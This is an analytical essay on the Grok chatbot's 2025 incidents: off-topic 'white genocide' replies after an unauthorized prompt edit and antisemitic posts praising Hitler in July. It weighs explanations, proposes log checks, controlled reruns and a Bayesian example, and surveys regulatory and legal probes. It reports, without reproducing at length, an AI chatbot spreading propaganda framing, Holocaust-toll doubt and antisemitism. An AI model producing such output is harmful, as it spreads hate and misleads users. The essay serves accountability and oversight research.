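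The irrelevance of Grok's replies is better evidence of a mistake than their lack of conviction. DiResta notes that scholars of propaganda study how repetition and framing construct people's sense of reality. A reply that calls white genocide "highly debated" doesn't endorse the claim, but it does present a baseless claim as an open question, and a propagandist might be satisfied with that.

If the instruction that Grok recited to Zeynep Tufekci is genuine, its author asked for both the digressions and the doubtful tone. Defector quotes a longer version than most reports do. It applied even to unrelated questions, and it told Grok to highlight "the need for more primary data" and to remain sceptical of mainstream accounts that dismissed the genocide claims. But the wording is unconfirmed, and even if it is genuine, its author may have expected only a slight slant in Grok's answers and never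 tested it on unrelated posts.

The next morning, Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll, professing scepticism "without primary evidence". This wording is similar to the longer version of the May edit, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the edit contributed to the reply, although the approved prompt also explains it. If the edit did contribute, whoever made it probably did not intend that, since doubt about the Holocaust would hardly have won sympathy for white farmers.

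VentureBeat listed a disgruntled employee making a statement among the possible explanations, along with a political stunt and a bad experiment. The absurd result would have suited an employee who wanted to ridicule Musk's favourite cause, because Musk's own chatbot was raising it under videos of kittens. But the only evidence for this theory is that it fits the result, and a clumsy attempt to please Musk would have looked the same from outside.

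Clumsiness is the more likely explanation for the May edit, because it requires no elaborate motive and people often write instructions that a model applies too widely. Whoever made the edit probably wanted Grok to take the "white genocide" claim more seriously, but not to bring it up in answers about baseball. In that case, the edit was poorly written, and xAI also failed to supervise that person if neither Musk nor a deputy had asked for it.

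## What records and tests would tell the explanations apart

xAI's records probably show who edited Grok's prompt on 14 May 2025. Software companies normally keep their code in a system that stores the time of every change, the lines added or removed, and the account responsible. xAI dated the edit to about 3:15 AM, so it presumably had such a record, but nobody outside the company has seen it.

### What each explanation predicts

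The rogue edit column applies to May and the reactivated instructions column to July. The other two apply to both episodes.

| Evidence | Owner instruction | Rogue edit (May) | Reactivated instructions (July) | Emergent drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and author in the change log | An engineer or deputy makes the edit soon after hearing from Musk | One employee makes it alone | An update of 7 July changes other code and brings the old lines back | No edit asks for anything close to what Grok posted |
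| Messages | Musk or a deputy asks for the change | Nobody asks, and colleagues are surprised | Engineers discuss an unrelated feature, then hunt for a bug | Someone asks for something modest, and staff later wonder why Grok went so far |
| Review approvals | A senior person approves the change or waives review | The employee avoids review | A reviewer misses the old lines, or nobody looks | Reviewers approve a change that looks harmless |
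| Full text sent to the model | Wording that follows Musk's wishes | A line about South Africa, starting at about 3:15 AM on 14 May | The eleven old lines, starting at about 11 PM on 7 July | Mild instructions, perhaps with hostile posts from X |
| Model version in use | No clear prediction | The same model before and after the edit | The same model before and after the update | A new or newly trained model, unless hostile posts were enough |
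| Fine-tuning data | Possibly examples chosen to move Grok's politics | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant | Partisan or "politically incorrect" examples, but no praise of Hitler |
| Rerun of the threads | Grok posts roughly what the instruction asks for | The same as for owner instruction | Antisemitic replies appear with the old lines and vanish without them | They persist without the old lines, or go far beyond any instruction |

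The change log would name the account that made the edit, but this might not show whether the owner ordered the edit or an engineer made it without permission, because we would expect to see an engineer's account in both cases. If the engineer bypassed the usual system and changed the live prompt directly, the log might not contain the edit, and investigators would need login records from the servers.

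A missing approval would not separate these two explanations either, since both allow for an engineer who skipped review. An approval from someone senior, however, would contradict xAI's account. The best evidence of who wanted the change would be the messages sent in the hours before it.

The full text sent to the model would settle more technical questions than any other record. xAI's software has to assemble that text for every reply, so the company could have stored it. A few surviving examples from 14 May would show whether the instruction Grok recited to Zeynep Tufekci was genuine, and whether Colin Fraser was right about a hidden "Post Analysis". Examples from 8 July would show which posts the text included when Grok brought up Jewish surnames in threads that had not mentioned Jews.

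The easiest record to find is probably the one showing which model version was running. Wyatt Walls suspected that Grok 4 was already answering on X before its launch, and one line in a deployment log could confirm or refute this. Checking the fine-tuning data would take much more work, because investigators would have to search thousands of examples for anything like the "divisive facts" that Musk had requested, then find out whether the reply bot was using a model trained on them by early July.

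### Rerunning the July threads

xAI tested parts of the July prompt itself, but it published no failure rates and did not report comparing different models. A better experiment would vary the instructions and the weights separately and keep everything else the same.

1. Collect about 200 threads from 5 to 8 July. They should include threads full of hostile posts, threads where Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, and ordinary requests for fact checks.
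2. Restore everything Grok read in each thread, including images and search results. Live search would spoil the test, because it would now return more than a year of news about "MechaHitler". Grok 4 had already picked the name up from the web by 15 July, as Willison recorded.
3. Take two versions of the full instructions, one from early June and one from 8 July, and two sets of weights from the same dates.
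4. Generate 100 replies to each thread with each of the four combinations, with the output filter switched off. That makes 80,000 replies.
5. Shuffle the replies and have several people score them without knowing which combination produced them.

If 3,000 independent replies contain no antisemitism, the true rate is probably below 0.1% (a rate of 0.1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time). But replies to the same thread resemble each other, so testing more threads provides more information than generating more replies to the same ones.

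Scoring would also be hard to keep blind, because the old instructions told Grok to write like a human and leave out citations, and scorers might guess from the style which replies came from the July prompt. Narrow questions would help, such as whether a reply blames Jews as a group or praises Hitler.

| June prompt, June model | July prompt, June model | June prompt, July model | July prompt, July model | Most likely reading |
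|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | High | The July instructions were enough with either model |
| Low | Low | High | High | The change in weights was enough with either prompt |
| Low | Low | Low | High | The outburst needed both the July instructions and the July model |
| Low | High | High | High | Either change was enough without the other |
| High | High | High | High | The threads and search results were enough with any of these versions |
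| Low | Low | Low | Low | The rerun has left out something that mattered |

In practice the rates would rarely be so clear-cut. If I and M stand for the June instructions and model, and I′ and M′ for the July ones, the harm that comes from the combination is

r(I′, M′) − r(I′, M) − r(I, M′) + r(I, M)

where r is the share of antisemitic replies. With the invented rates from the earlier comparison of a well-guarded and a loosely guarded model (10%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, in that order), the result is 9.81 percentage points. If the June and July weights turned out to be the same file, half of the experiment would be unnecessary, and retraining between those dates could not be the explanation.

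The researchers could then test the July instructions line by line. Removing a line would show whether the outburst depended on it, and adding only that line to the June prompt would show whether it was enough to cause the outburst. Both tests are necessary because, if either of two lines could cause the outburst, removing them one at a time would change nothing and both would look harmless. Replacing the hostile search results with neutral ones would show whether the antisemitism came from the search results.

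Rerunning the May incident would be simpler. Researchers would add the unauthorized edit to the approved prompt and ask Grok about puppies, baseball and South African politics. They could also ask how many Jews Hitler killed, a few thousand times with the edit and a few thousand times without it. If Grok doubted the Holocaust death toll about as often without the edit, the approved prompt would explain the 15 May reply better than the edit would.

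Rerunning the models could not show who asked for an instruction. It is also possible only if xAI kept the weights of Grok 3 and Grok 4, since it has retired both models and released neither.

### A test that outsiders could run

Migliarini and colleagues released their collection of 182,707 public conversations with the reply bot as a list of post numbers, with a tool for fetching the text from X. Posts that X has deleted can't be fetched, so the collection is a poor source for the worst threads of 8 July. But X had no reason to delete harmless replies about football or the weather, and those could help test xAI's account.

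If the old instructions became active at about 11 PM Pacific on 7 July, Grok's replies should have become chattier and cited sources less often from that hour until xAI disabled the bot, in every kind of thread. Researchers could count these features hour by hour to check for a sudden change at that time. A similar change on 4 or 5 July would suggest an earlier alteration that xAI did not mention.

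If the conversations are spread evenly over the seven months, more than 500 of them should fall in the 16 hours of the faulty update, which is enough to detect a marked change in style. Researchers would have to compare the old instructions with the prompt already in use, because a line that appeared in both would make no difference. Nobody seems to have published such a count. It could not explain the antisemitism, but it would independently check the start time xAI gave.

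### A worked example for May

Bayes' rule can show how strongly the public evidence about the May posts supports each explanation. The calculation multiplies each explanation's starting probability by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all three, so that the results add up to 100%.

The numbers here are illustrative. So that the explanations don't overlap, "owner instruction" means any edit that Musk or a deputy asked for, even if the engineer skipped review. A "rogue edit" is one that nobody senior asked for, and "drift" means that nobody added an instruction about South Africa. Each explanation starts with a probability of one third. The evidence is that Grok raised a single off-topic subject, and that it started and stopped doing so abruptly.

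| Explanation | Starting probability | Probability of the evidence | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner instruction | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 49.5% |
| Rogue edit | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 49.5% |
| Emergent drift | 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 1% |

The evidence nearly rules out drift but doesn't help distinguish between the other two explanations. Even someone who initially gave drift a 90% probability and each of the others 5% would end up giving drift about 17%.

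xAI's silence about the culprit doesn't help much. Suppose the company would stay silent with probability 0.95 if Musk or a deputy had asked for the edit, and 0.8 if an employee had acted alone, because employers often protect the privacy of staff they discipline. (For drift, take 0.9.) Owner instruction then rises to about 54% and the rogue edit falls to about 45%. xAI was more forthcoming about the employee in February, so perhaps 0.8 is too high. With 0.6 instead, the figures become roughly 61% and 38%, which is still a long way from an answer.

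Finding a message from Musk asking for the edit would raise the probability of owner instruction from 54% to about 99%. This assumes investigators would have a 30% chance of finding such a message if he or a deputy had ordered the edit, and a 0.3% chance if neither had, since a message could be fake or refer to something else. A thorough search that found nothing would lower the probability only to about 45%, because Musk could have given the order by phone or a deputy could have given it for him.

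This calculation doesn't carry over to July, when the explanations can easily be true together.

### What the published prompts leave out

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, said publishing prompts was xAI's main "trust us" argument after the South Africa posts. "Turns out they don't publish all of them," Gruber (2025) added in July.

The instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts were not in the published file. Anyone who read that file on 8 July would have seen the line about "politically incorrect" claims and could reasonably have blamed it instead.

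Willison suggested that xAI update the public files automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. That would fix the delays and omissions that come with copying by hand, but it would not have revealed July's extra lines unless the system also published whatever other software had added. One of the files xAI changed on 15 July has a name ending in ".j2", the usual ending for a template. A template is a text with gaps that software fills in for each reply, so publishing one does not show what went into the gaps.

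More reliably, the company could store the complete text Grok received before each reply and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The company could keep users' data private, and an auditor who later received the stored text could check that nobody had rewritten it. The public would still learn nothing about the model's weights, which is one reason outside access to the company's records matters.

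### Who could obtain the records

The European Commission has come closest to investigating the July posts. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that on 19 September 2025 the Commission sent X a request for information about Grok, which included questions about the reply bot's antisemitic posts of mid-2025. Neither side seems to have published the answers.

In January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of the year, extending an earlier order about X's algorithms. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission doubted X's compliance and might need access to the documents. Sexual images of women and children prompted the order, but VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026* reports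 that Regnier also mentioned antisemitic content. The order therefore probably protects the records of the July episode that X holds. It is less clear whether it covers change logs that belonged to xAI.

Later that month the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission can demand more information, interview people and carry out inspections, according to Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). The investigation is broad enough to include the "MechaHitler" posts, and an inspection could in principle recover the text sent to the model.

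In December 2026 the investigation was still open, but the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle treats it as a case about sexual images. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), she finds that none of X's three annual reports on the risks of its service mentions Grok, so they will not explain either episode. She argues that Grok belonged in them because it is either part of X's service or closely connected to it. The same argument would help the Commission demand records about the reply bot. She also notes that the US government is pressing Europe to enforce the law less strictly.

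Grok's Holocaust denial is among the subjects of a French criminal inquiry, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Prosecutors opened the inquiry in January 2025 to examine X's algorithm and handling of data, and police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026. Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, did not appear for questioning on 20 April, Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk*.

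On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges were taking over the inquiry. It asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X and xAI under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If any of the four refuse to appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same legal effect as a formal investigation. Musk had apparently not been placed under formal investigation by late August, when Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime section, was calling for it in a forthcoming book. Musk has called the inquiry politically motivated.

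The denial that concerned the prosecutors appears to be an answer about the gas chambers at Auschwitz that Grok wrote in French in November 2025, six months after the 15 May reply. The judges could still ask for Grok's earlier instructions to see whether this was a recurring fault. But the inquiry doesn't seem to cover the South Africa edit, and records of an edit made in California are unlikely to be in X's Paris office.

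American lawsuits could force the company to give opposing parties relevant records through a process called discovery. Devin Kim, the dismissed engineer, filed the suit closest to these events. His lawyers cite the July posts, so they have reason to ask for records of the internal investigation into those posts, but less reason to ask who made the May edit.

The newer state lawsuits are about sexual images. On 1 December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, accusing the companies of ignoring years of warnings. The claims concern images of real people, including children in the state (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). In discovery, the state could obtain Musk's messages about what limits Grok should have. If it looks far enough back, some of those messages may concern the spring and summer of 2025, but a court can limit the search to documents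 about images.

Virginia and Oregon filed similar complaints against SpaceX and X in November. The complaints quote safety instructions that told Grok to presume good faith and not to assume that the words "teenage" and "girl" refer to a minor, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired report. Prosecutors are already using the wording of Grok's instructions as evidence of what the company intended, and the wording of the May edit could be used the same way if it became public.

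*Pédocriminalité* (Jonniaux, 2026) reports on an August 2026 lawsuit in which a victim of child sexual abuse accuses xAI of training Grok on images of her abuse. Discovery might show how xAI collected and recorded its training data, though it is unlikely to extend to political fine-tuning. According to the article's headline, the case could force Musk to destroy Grok. If a court order also covered the 2025 models, nobody could rerun the July threads on them.

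The press has already reported on some internal documents. Vergnolle cites one such report, which put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would help explain why Grok could keep posting antisemitic replies for hours on 8 July, but it wouldn't show who wrote the instructions.

The newest possible source of evidence is an audit, because SpaceX agreed in December 2026 to hire outside auditors. An audit of the company's current controls would not have to cover either episode. The auditors may well check whether one engineer can still change Grok's live prompt without a second person's approval, but they could do that without opening the logs from May 2025.
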